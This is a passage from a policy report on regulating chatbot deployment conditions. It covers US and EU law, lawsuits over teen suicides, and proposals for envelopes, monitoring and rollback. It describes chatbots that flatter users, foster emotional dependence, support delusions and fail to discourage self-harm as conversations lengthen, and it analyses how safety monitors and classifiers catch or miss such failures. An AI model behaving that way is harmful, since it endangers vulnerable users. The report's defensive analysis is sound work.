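In the US, the laws may be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) notes that many state laws on children's online safety have faced such challenges. New York's ban on opinions and flattery is probably more vulnerable than California's time limit, because it regulates what the chatbot says. Both states included severability clauses, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others can remain in force.

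### Loopholes sought by companies

Some critics think the laws cover too little. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports for NPR that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their key products. An exemption for general-purpose assistants, for example, would protect companies from unsuitable rules but could also leave the chatbots that most children use outside the law.

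The definition of a minor can create another loophole. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a Hawaii bill under which some duties applied only if the company had "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Safety advocates worry that a company could avoid these duties by not asking users' ages, especially when people use a chatbot without an account. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group whose members include Google and OpenAI, objects to the provisions for different reasons.

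New York's new law also uses "actual knowledge", but its age-check requirement largely closes this loophole. A company that never asks users' ages must not offer the prohibited features to anyone in the state. California similarly requires a company to treat users as children unless it determines their ages.

Industry groups also got some of what they wanted in SB 1119. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the June draft too prescriptive, and American Innovators Network thought it would cost start-ups too much. The final law requires audits every two years instead of every year and delays them for smaller companies. These changes are a reasonable concession on cost, but they mean a small companion app with risky memory and persona settings could operate for years without an outside audit.

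### Adults have much less protection

Most of the stricter duties apply only to minors. In the earlier example, the companion app's users are adults alone at home. In California, the company would need a crisis protocol for such users, and would have to tell them that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. The time and memory limits would not apply once the company had established that the user was an adult. In New York, the app could flatter the same user and use years of personal notes once an age check had confirmed that the user was an adult.

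Some states protect adults a little more. Washington, for instance, requires companies to prevent a chatbot from claiming to any user that it is human. China goes much further, applying its two-hour reminders and its ban on encouraging emotional dependence through excessive agreement to users of every age. It reserves its strictest rules for minors, who may not have virtual partners or relatives.

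Just Security argues that the US should also treat emotional dependence as a risk for adults, ideally through federal law. The case is fairly strong, since the delusional conversations researchers have studied show that adults are at risk too. But adults have a stronger claim than children to choose their own company, and people in China who lost personas of dead relatives suffered a real loss. Regulators would also find it hard to distinguish dependence from comfort. Even China's mandatory safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, so a company may have to infer it from measures such as hours of use.

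## Who is liable when a deployment choice causes harm?

The stricter chatbot statutes mainly protect children, but adults can also sue a company whose product injures them, and families can sue after a death. These claims rest on general rules about unsafe products, so they don't depend on a legislature having foreseen the particular harm. Since 2024, US families and state governments have brought such cases against chatbot companies. In the EU, a new directive extends product liability to software from 9 December 2026.

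### When a setting becomes a defect

Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains that US product claims usually fall into three groups. A manufacturing defect is a fault in how the product was made, such as one that causes a soda bottle to explode. A design defect affects every copy, and a failure to warn leaves users without enough information about the risks. Claims against chatbot companies mostly concern design and warnings. A claimant can argue negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless, or strict liability, which generally does not. Either way, the claimant must show that the defect caused the injury.

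State courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, courts compare the dangers of a design with its advantages and with the cost of a safer alternative. California courts accept either test. Under California's risk-benefit test, once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. Many other states require the claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

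Safer alternatives are how a product decision becomes a safety question in court. A company may have turned memory on because customers like it, but a court can ask whether leaving it off would have prevented an injury at a reasonable cost. In negligence cases, lawyers often express this comparison with a formula from a 1947 judgment by Judge Learned Hand:

**B < P × L**

A company that skips a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L).

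Suppose that turning memory off for every user of the companion app would cost $40 million a year in lost usefulness and prevent two serious injuries, each valued at $5 million. The company could reasonably leave memory on, because turning it off would cost more than the $10 million in injuries it would prevent. But turning it off only for users who have mentioned suicide might cost $1 million and prevent one of those injuries, so failing to do that could be negligent. Courts rarely have such precise figures, but the example shows why a claimant would usually do better to propose a narrow change than to challenge a whole feature.

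| Alternative design | Claimant's argument | Company's likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off by default | Stored profiles made several models agree more with their users | Many users want memory, and forgetting can hide earlier signs of danger |
| Session ends when a user expresses suicidal intent | Long histories made models worse at discouraging self-harm | The user may be left alone in a crisis |
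| Alert to a parent or human reviewer | Somebody outside the conversation can help | False alarms, loss of privacy, and users who hide how they feel |

California's new rule that memory must be off by default for children will make it harder to argue that the first alternative is impractical.

A claimant who sues for failure to warn must show that a proper warning would have changed what happened. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes would not warn anyone that its safeguards may weaken after several hundred messages.

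### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and other personas, for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google that October. She alleges that Sewell became addicted to the app and believed that a character from *Game of Thrones* was real.

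In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to continue. At that stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the app caused Sewell's death.

The defendants had argued that Character.AI was a service, which would have put it outside product liability law. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than the "ideas or expressions" within it. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Garcia also complained about sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, which are content, but the court reasoned that these harmful interactions were possible only because of the alleged defects.

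On this reasoning, memory defaults and session limits should count as design, because a company sets them before anyone knows what the chatbot will write. Sycophancy is harder to classify because it results from training and prompts, but users encounter it only in the chatbot's words.

The court also found that Garcia had adequately alleged a duty of care, because the defendants had released an app with foreseeable risks they could control. It let her claims over failure to warn and deceptive practices proceed, along with a claim that Google had aided the app's maker by supplying specialised computing services while knowing of the danger. It dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

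Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the decision as extending to chatbots an approach that courts had developed for social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, suggests that early wins of this kind may give claimants false hope. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several lawsuits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement. No jury considered whether the app was defective, and one trial court's ruling does not bind other courts.

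### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, the day the company acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) calls the case the first of its kind against OpenAI. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn.

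Several of the parents' allegations concern deployment conditions:

- **Memory.** OpenAI turned memory on by default, and ChatGPT used what it had stored about Adam to make its replies more persuasive to him. Its memory also recorded that he was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".
- **Long conversations.** OpenAI tested GPT-4o's handling of requests for self-harm instructions with single prompts, on which it scored 100%. When the company later tested the same model over several turns, the score fell to 73.5%.
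- **Release.** OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o before a competing Google product.

The memory allegation supports the claim that personalisation made the product more dangerous. It also suggests that OpenAI's system held information that could have triggered stronger protection. A company that keeps a detailed record of a user will find it harder to argue that it could not have known the user was a child in distress.

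In October 2025 the parents amended their complaint to add an allegation that OpenAI weakened its safeguards shortly before launching GPT-4o, by telling the model to stay in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing to continue. By their account, OpenAI had previously used something close to ending the session, which makes that an obvious alternative design.

The case has not gone to trial. A court order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists it among the California lawsuits proposed for coordination, along with one by Allan Brooks, whose three weeks of delusional conversations Adler analysed. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco was overseeing 33 coordinated cases by 1 December 2026. The parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service.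 OpenAI argues it is a service, while the families point to design choices such as emotional intimacy.

### The eight states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed a separate suit in their own state's courts, but the suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The states were following a successful example, since Meta had recently agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

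The states mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not. They also allege that the company used sycophancy and imitated human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

These are mostly consumer protection claims, so a state that alleges deception can generally rely on what the company told the public, without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular person's death. The state still has to show that those statements were misleading, and general commitments to safety may be too vague for that.

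Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders requiring OpenAI to modify ChatGPT, as well as penalties and damages. OpenAI responded that it had already introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections.

### Speech, misuse and terms of service

Chatbot companies argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In Garcia's case, the court accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But it found that the defendants had not explained why a language model's words are speech, and it was "not prepared" to hold that they were at that stage. A better-argued version of the defence could still succeed. OpenAI faces the same dispute in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow argues that free speech does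 not shield the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

A second defence blames the user. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines, OpenAI attributed Adam's injuries at least partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms, it noted, barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. This defence is fairly weak when the misuse is predictable, and a company can easily predict that some teenagers will ignore an age rule. It is stronger when a user hides a plan from the chatbot. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

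Terms of service also offer limited protection, because minors can usually cancel contracts. Garcia disavowed any agreement her son had made with Character Technologies. But warnings can help a company. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that when a radio host sued OpenAI for defamation over a false statement by ChatGPT, a Georgia court counted OpenAI's many warnings about errors in the company's favour. OpenAI won, but the case involved one factual error and no physical injury, so it is a poor guide to the suicide cases.

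### Proving that the setting caused the harm

Causation may be the companies' best defence. Someone who dies by suicide may have been ill for years, and OpenAI says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Causation is even harder to prove for a claimant who blames one deployment condition, because the same conversation might have gone wrong without it.

Experiments that compare conditions could help. If harm occurs at a rate r₁ with a feature and r₀ without it, and the feature never prevents harm, the share of cases with the feature that would not have happened otherwise is:

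**(r₁ − r₀) / r₁**

US courts have sometimes used this reasoning in cases about medicines and toxic substances. The usual civil standard is "more likely than not", so the share must exceed 50%, which means the feature must more than double the risk.

In *DelusionEval*, a longer history raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. About 27% of the failures with the longer history are therefore attributable to it, so on this evidence alone it would probably not count as the cause of any one failure. GPT-5.2's error rate on moral questions rose from 5.7% to 41.2% with notes from the memory product Mem0, which makes the share attributable to the notes 86%.

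Both figures concern a model's replies, and a claimant would still have to connect a reply to the injury. Chat logs may provide better evidence than averages, particularly if a lawyer can replay the conversation with the feature turned off. In strict liability cases, California courts also allow claimants to use a company's later safety changes to show that a safer design was feasible, so OpenAI's parental controls could become evidence against the company.

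### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Directive 2024/2853, summarised by EU Monitor, replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were at fault. It expressly covers software, which avoids the American argument over whether software is a product or a service. Claims can cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, among other losses. Covington (2025) expects the changes to lead to more claims.

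Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One factor in judging this is the effect of any ability "to continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

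The EU's revised Product Liability Directive could cover the companion app whose behaviour drifted without anyone changing it. Whether the app's memory feature counts as learning would matter less than under the AI Act, because Article 7 of the Directive lets a court consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer could reasonably expect people to use the product.

The directive also makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after a product goes on sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from something within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. If an update made the companion app much more sycophantic and a user suffered a psychotic episode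 as a result, the company could not escape liability by showing that the original version was safe. It could also be liable for failing to fix a danger that appeared after release.

More than one company may have to pay. If the app company builds a defective model into its product, the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a component. Another business that substantially modifies the app outside the original manufacturer's control becomes a manufacturer itself. None of them can use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person.

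Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* highlights two changes: access to evidence and presumptions that a company can rebut. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has a plausible case, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. These rules could greatly help a claimant who has the chat but not the system prompt or test results.

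Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* explains that the new rules cover products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, a date clarified by a correction to the directive. Older products remain under the old rules. It may be hard to say which rules apply to a chatbot that launched years ago and has changed every few weeks since, although a substantial modification could make it a new product.

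EU countries must also write the directive into national law by the same date, but many were running late. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills in June 2026. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) also describes uneven progress and predicts some procedural differences between countries. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured user would have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

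### Late and uneven protection

Liability can cover harms that no rule describes. In one of the San Francisco cases, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT became a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers before the boy died by suicide. Legislatures are unlikely to have foreseen a need to regulate conversations about Stoicism. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge kept an alleged stalker's ChatGPT account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports.

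Compensation takes much longer. Garcia reached a settlement almost two years after her son's death, and the Raines were still waiting for a trial more than 15 months after they sued. By the time a court rules on a model and its settings, the company may have replaced both.

Protection also depends on who was harmed and where. Nine state courts may now reach different conclusions about the same OpenAI products. In litigation over social media, a California appeals court refused to let four school districts sue for negligence and nuisance, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Courts could also bar schools from suing over the costs of pupils' dependence on chatbots. A student who gradually withdraws from friends but has no diagnosable injury would probably have no product liability claim in the EU and a difficult one in the US.

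Lawsuits also give courts a selective view of a product, because a jury hears about the person a memory feature harmed but rarely about the people it helped. The threat of large damages could therefore lead companies to remove useful features. A verdict would establish only that one combination of settings was unsafe for one person, so other companies would still not know how many turns to allow in a conversation or which memories to delete.

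## What would rules for deployment conditions have to contain?

Rules for deployment conditions would have to apply before an injury, whereas courts act after one. They would require a company to declare the conditions in which its system is acceptably safe, test the system across those conditions and keep it within them. The company would also need a plan for changes, a way to notice failures in use, a safe response when the system leaves those conditions, and records that let it trace and undo a fault.

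A hypothetical assistant shows how these parts could work together. A company sells the assistant to adults, runs it on a model licensed from another developer, and lets it store notes about each user. Users hold a million sessions a day. All numbers in this example are invented.

### A declared envelope

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes that AI systems in general have an operational design domain, a set of limits on use like the one car makers declare for automated driving. Without such limits, Khlaaf argues, a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks. The paper also distinguishes a safe system from one that does what its makers intended. An assistant that remembers a user's beliefs and adapts to them may do harm while working as designed.

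The company therefore starts by defining the harm. It counts a reply as a serious failure if the reply encourages self-harm or supports a delusional belief. It then declares an envelope:

| Condition | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Model | One named version at one reasoning-effort setting |
| System prompt | Version 12, with a choice of four tones |
| Persistent memory | At most 200 notes, none older than a year |
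| Session length | At most 120 replies |
| Tools | Web search and read-only access to a calendar |
| Users | Adults who have passed an age check |

Software outside the model can enforce all of these limits, although age checks are sometimes wrong. A limit on subjects would be much weaker if the company only wrote it into the system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested whether models set up for one purpose would refuse questions outside it, and none did so reliably. Extra prompting that directed the model back to its instructions or to the user's question helped substantially.

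A task can fall outside the envelope even if the system is able to do it. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI agents, gives the example of a robot that can move safely through a crowded hospital corridor at an hour when hospital policy forbids it. Once the robot leaves its permitted domain, the later safety guarantees no longer hold. Similarly, the assistant might be good at sending emails, but the company has not tested it with that tool, so the test results do not cover emails.

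### Tests that set the limits

The company arrived at 120 replies by testing longer sessions. For each memory setting, it ran 10,000 conversations in which a model, or less often a person, played a distressed or deluded user. The table shows how often the next reply was a serious failure in conversations that had been safe until then.

| Replies | Memory off | Memory on |
|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
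| 21–60 | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| 61–120 | 0.02% | 0.05% |
| 121–200 | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| **At least one failure by reply 120** | 2.2% | 4.5% |
| **At least one failure by reply 200** | 4.5% | 18.6% |

The ceiling is 5% of these high-risk conversations. With memory on, the assistant stays below it for 120 replies but is far above it by reply 200. With memory off, the company could allow 200 replies. An envelope can therefore let customers choose between a longer session without memory and a shorter, more personal session with it.

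The number of tests also affects whether the company can reasonably claim to be under the ceiling. With 10,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval around 4.5% runs from about 4.1% to 4.9%, which is entirely below the ceiling. With 2,000, it would run from about 3.6% to 5.4%, and the upper end would be above the ceiling.

A company that chose its own ceiling could do so after seeing the results. *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026) criticises the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 for relying mainly on companies' own assessments, including their own definitions of harmful behaviour. Belli prefers the approach of EU food law, in which the law defines "safe", the seller is responsible for meeting that definition, and national authorities take samples. A regulator could similarly set the ceiling for the assistant and repeat some of the tests. Experiments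 cannot settle whether 5% is acceptable, because that is a value judgement.

### A change plan for prompts, memory and tools

Lee and colleagues describe how to maintain a safety case for a system that keeps changing. After each update, the company shows that it followed its approved procedure, that the new version is no less safe than the old one, and that safety measurements from live use remain within limits it declared in advance. In their example, "no less safe" means that tests find no statistically significant decline. This is too lenient for rare failures, because a small test will often miss a real decline. The plan should instead require enough tests to rule out a failure rate above the ceiling.

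The assistant's change plan could sort changes like this:

- **Model.** A new version must pass the whole test again, with memory on and off, against the same 5% ceiling.
- **System prompt.** Factual corrections need a short test. A new tone, or new instructions for handling a crisis, needs the whole test.
- **Memory.** The company may change how the software selects notes if it repeats the test with 50, 100 and 200 notes in store. A limit above 200 needs new approval.
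- **Tools.** The company may add tools that only read information, after a test with each one. Tools that send messages or spend money need new approval.

Even short prompt edits need some testing, as Anthropic's line about answer length showed. But a company also has to act quickly in an emergency, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. The plan could let the company switch immediately to any settings it has already tested, such as having memory turned off. It would allow an untested emergency prompt for only a few days.

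### Monitoring a million sessions a day

The company also has to monitor the assistant in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but no trusted standards for what to measure, how often, or what to do about an anomaly.

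Suppose a classifier reads each of the assistant's sessions as it unfolds, including the earlier replies. It flags 90% of the sessions that contain a serious failure and 1% of the others. A second model then checks the flagged sessions and keeps the flag on 90% of the real failures and 5% of the false alarms.

| Sessions per day | All | Flagged by the classifier | Kept by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|
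| With a serious failure | 500 | 450 | 405 |
| Without one | 999,500 | 9,995 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,445 | 905 |
| Share with a serious failure | 0.05% | 4% | 45% |

Even a false alarm rate of 1% produces almost 10,000 false alarms a day, about 22 for every real failure caught. If a person spent five minutes on each flagged session, the company would need around 145 reviewers working six hours a day. The second check reduces this to about 13, but the two stages together miss 95 of the 500 failures. They would probably miss more in practice, because two models can make the same mistakes.

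*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) proposes a more ambitious monitor that estimates risk continuously and needs no access to a system's internals. The monitor predicts the next exchange between the system and its surroundings, then measures how surprising the actual exchange was. It uses this measurement to update its estimates of the risk from the system's data, hardware and model. Each source has a risk budget, which is the most risk the operator will accept from it. When an estimate exceeds its budget, the monitor can restrict that part of the system.

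Banerjee and Raju derive an upper limit on false alarms:

**P(false alarm) ≤ ½ · exp(−(b − z)² / 2v)**

Here b is the level that sets off an alarm, z is the average estimate when nothing is wrong, and v is the variance of the estimate. Setting b 2.8 standard deviations above z would keep false alarms to about 1%. A higher b would reduce them further but delay detection of a real problem.

This 1% false alarm rate applies to each check. With 50 independent checks per session, about 40% of harmless sessions would set off at least one alarm, so a rule has to specify whether its false alarm rate is per reply or per session.

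CENTRY would be hard to use as a legal standard at present. The formula assumes that estimates follow a bell curve around a stable average, and Banerjee and Raju advise measuring this for each system. Their basic version has no separate components for memory, tools or session length, although an operator could add them. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of danger. A user's switch from recipes to a bereavement may register as surprising although nothing has gone wrong, and an assistant's repeated flattery of a lonely user is predictable even though it may be harmful.

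### Reading private conversations

Monitoring means reading private conversations. In the example, software reads every session and staff read 905 a day, about 500 of which contain no serious failure. Over a year, staff would read more than 180,000 conversations without a serious failure, probably including things users had told nobody else.

Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Aggregate totals protect users but hide individual cases, and even a record without a name can identify someone through its timestamps and activities. Outside scrutiny is even harder. Belli points out that researchers can partly study social media through public profiles, whereas only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. Auditors may have to ask users to donate their chats. Companies can also withdraw access they gave voluntarily, as Meta did in 2024 when it closed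 CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to study Facebook and Instagram.

The best reply to the privacy objection is to limit what each party can see. Reviewers could see only the relevant part of a session, without the user's name, and the company could delete the copy after a fixed period. The law could forbid the company to use these copies for advertising or training. An auditor could run its own classifier on the company's servers and take away only the totals. Closer study would need more access, and Belli cites the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives researchers a legal route to platforms' private data.

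These measures make monitoring less intrusive, but a reviewer often needs the earlier messages to judge whether a reply was dangerous, and those messages are also the most likely to reveal who the user is. Some people may stop confiding in the assistant once they know a person might read the conversation.

### When to test again

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes drift bounds for models that learn in use. A model would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version evaluators tested, and going further would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The Initiative also wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid. It acknowledges that these ideas are not fully developed.

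The main gap is that researchers have no agreed measure of how far a system has changed. Comparing weights would miss changes caused by memory, and even a small change in the weights might remove an important refusal. Comparing answers to fixed questions is closer to what matters, but a company could train its model on those questions. AI judges may also disagree about the same answers, as they did in Ding and colleagues' study.

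A rule can partly avoid this problem by comparing each product with its own baseline. The assistant's reviewers normally confirm about 405 serious failures a day. If the daily average over a week rises above 500, the company must repeat its tests within 14 days and limit sessions to 60 replies in the meantime. Such a rise would almost never happen by chance, but an influx of vulnerable users could cause it, so the company would also have to check whether its mix of users had changed.

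The raw number of alarms would be a much worse trigger. If real failures doubled to 1,000 a day, the classifier's alarms would increase by only 4%, from 10,445 to 10,890. An increase in its false alarm rate from 1% to 1.05% would have about the same effect.

Some events should require new tests even if the failure count stays level, because the classifier may be missing a new kind of failure. These include a serious incident, a new use that many customers have adopted, and the expiry of the test results, perhaps after six months. This approach works reasonably well for one product, but it doesn't let a regulator compare two companies that define failure differently. There is no good solution to that problem until researchers agree on common measures.

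For systems that change their weights, the Initiative also suggests looking inside the network. If researchers had identified, say, 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods assume a fixed network, so this remains a research goal.

Two of the Initiative's other proposals are easier to apply to the assistant. One is to separate the parts that ensure safety from the parts that learn, which the company can do by running its crisis classifier outside the model, where no stored note can influence it. The other is continuous certification, in which a regulator monitors a system's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once. The regulator could receive daily failure totals without seeing any conversations.

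### What happens at the limit

Under the proposal for controlling agents, a system that leaves its domain must move to a minimal risk condition, the equivalent of a car pulling over. The final decision rests on a fixed yes-or-no rule so that auditors can follow it, and probability estimates only help set the safety margins.

This works for limits on things software can count, such as replies. If the limit is 120 replies, the app tells the user at reply 110 that the session will end soon and offers to save a summary. After reply 120, it opens a new session with the summary but without the history. The summary should cover only the task, because repeating any delusional beliefs the user has expressed would carry the problem into the new session.

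Alarms about a user's state of mind need a gentler response, because only 4% of them are correct. Ending every flagged session would needlessly cut off nearly 10,000 people a day, and could leave some of the other 450 alone in a crisis. The company could respond in stages:

1. After the classifier's alarm, the software withholds personal notes, except warnings about the user's safety, and shortens the history that the model receives. The conversation continues.
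2. If the second check agrees, the app displays crisis contacts and offers a conversation with a trained person. The assistant remains available until that person answers.
3. If the user declines, the conversation continues without memory or a persona, and the classifier checks every reply before the user sees it.

If 30% of the 905 users accepted the offer and each conversation took half an hour, the company would need about 23 trained staff working six hours a day. It could employ fewer staff by making the classifier less sensitive. A rule that limited only false alarms would encourage this, so the rules should also set a minimum share of real failures that the monitor must catch.

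The company would also have to test the restricted mode. Removing memory should reduce agreement with false beliefs, but it could upset users if the assistant suddenly seems to have forgotten them.

### Records, rollback and incident reports

Qiu proposes that operators keep numbered versions of the memory and the model, and record where each stored item came from and whether the user permitted its use. His position paper has no experiments, but it includes a formula that could help trace a failure.

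Suppose a user says that colleagues are tapping his phone, and the assistant stores this as a fact. A later summary describes him as "under surveillance at work", and the assistant then supports the belief. To find out whether the summary caused the bad reply, the company can run the same conversation many times with and without it:

**ΔUᵢ = E[U | c] − E[U | c without i]**

c is the full context, i is the suspected item, U is the quality of the outcome, and E is the average over the runs. In this example, U is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for a failure. If 70% of replies are safe with the summary and 95% are safe without it, ΔUᵢ is −0.25. The company can then remove the summary and the original note without deleting the user's dietary preferences or changing the model. The method can miss notes that duplicate each other, because removing one leaves the other in place, so the company should also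 try removing related notes together.

When a model update is faulty, the company can restore the earlier weights, but the notes written by the faulty version are still in memory. If each note records which model version wrote it, the company can set aside the suspect ones. For models that learn in use, the Oxford Initiative would also require detailed logs of what they learned, so that investigators could work out how their behaviour had changed.

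Keeping old versions conflicts with a user's wish to delete a memory. The company should delete the memory from every version and keep only a record that a deletion took place. It may then be unable to reconstruct a later failure, but that is a reasonable tradeoff for letting people control their own information.

Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases use different criteria, and that some experts did not know where to report harmful model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. A useful report would include the model and prompt versions, the reply number, the amount of memory, the tools in use, and the times of any alarm and response. The company could report serious injuries within a few days and publish monthly totals, along with the number of sessions that reached each length.

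Incident reports are poorly suited to small harms spread across thousands of people, such as a gradual loss of contact with friends. Surveys could help, but participants in the NIST workshops warned that most people ignore pop-up questions and that those who answer tend to be unhappy. The company would do better to follow a random group of users over several months.

### Dividing duties between two companies

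The company that sells the assistant controls the prompt and the memory, but only the developer can examine the model's training and weights, so neither can carry out all the duties alone. This is true whether the seller is called the deployer, as in NIST's usage, or the provider of the finished system, as it usually would be in EU law.

| Duty | Model developer | Company that sells the assistant |
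|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests long contexts with typical prompts and memories | Tests its own prompt, memory feature and tools |
| Changes | Gives 60 days' notice and keeps the old version available | Repeats its tests before switching |
| Monitoring | Looks for the same fault among several customers | Watches sessions and runs the fallback |
| Incidents | Warns other customers about faults in the model | Reports the failure and the conditions in which it occurred |

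Rao and colleagues report that developers often do not know how customers use their models, because nobody passes the information back. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and both sides have trade secrets. But a developer can learn a lot from the reply number, the amount of memory and the type of failure, without seeing the conversation or the prompt. Where that isn't enough, an independent auditor could examine both the prompt and the model in confidence. The developer would also need an exception to the notice period for urgent security repairs. These arrangements would make the division of knowledge between developers and customers fairly manageable.

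### Costs for small companies

Many of these costs do not depend on the number of customers. If tests, audits and records cost $600,000 a year, a company with two million users would pay 30 cents per user, and one with 10,000 users would pay $60. Participants in the NIST workshops also said that qualified staff were hard to hire.

Sharing the work of testing would be better than the simpler option of exempting small companies, because a small companion app can have riskier settings than a large general assistant. The model developer or a public body could test a standard configuration with a fixed memory feature, session limit and fallback. A small company that adopted it unchanged would only have to test its own prompt and tools. The company could also declare a narrower envelope, for example by leaving memory off, and avoid half of the tests. Outside firms already sell monitoring tools,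 but workshop participants did not know whether anyone had assessed them.

### Models that anyone can download

An envelope depends on a company that runs the system and can enforce the limits. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with any prompt, unlimited sessions and no filters. One participant in the NIST workshops called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

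The rules could still cover a company that offers an open-weight model as a service, because it controls the software around the model just as the assistant's seller does. For private copies, the developer can act only before release. It would have to test the model without safeguards, over very long contexts and with hostile prompts, because it cannot rely on users to observe any limits. If the results were unacceptable, it could withhold the weights. Once the weights are public, none of these proposals would prevent someone from running the model outside its declared envelope on a home computer.

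## Do deployment conditions belong to safety or to product decisions?

Someone at a company has to set the reply limit, decide whether memory is on by default, and approve a new tone. People who work on AI disagree about whether product teams should make these decisions alone or whether a safety team should be able to overrule them. Two failures in 2025 provide some evidence.

### Arguments for leaving them to product teams

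Adaptation is much of what people pay for in an AI system. An assistant that forgot every project and answered everyone in the same voice would be less useful. The people who build a product also usually know best how customers use it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement about its April 2025 update, points out that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that a single default could not suit them all.

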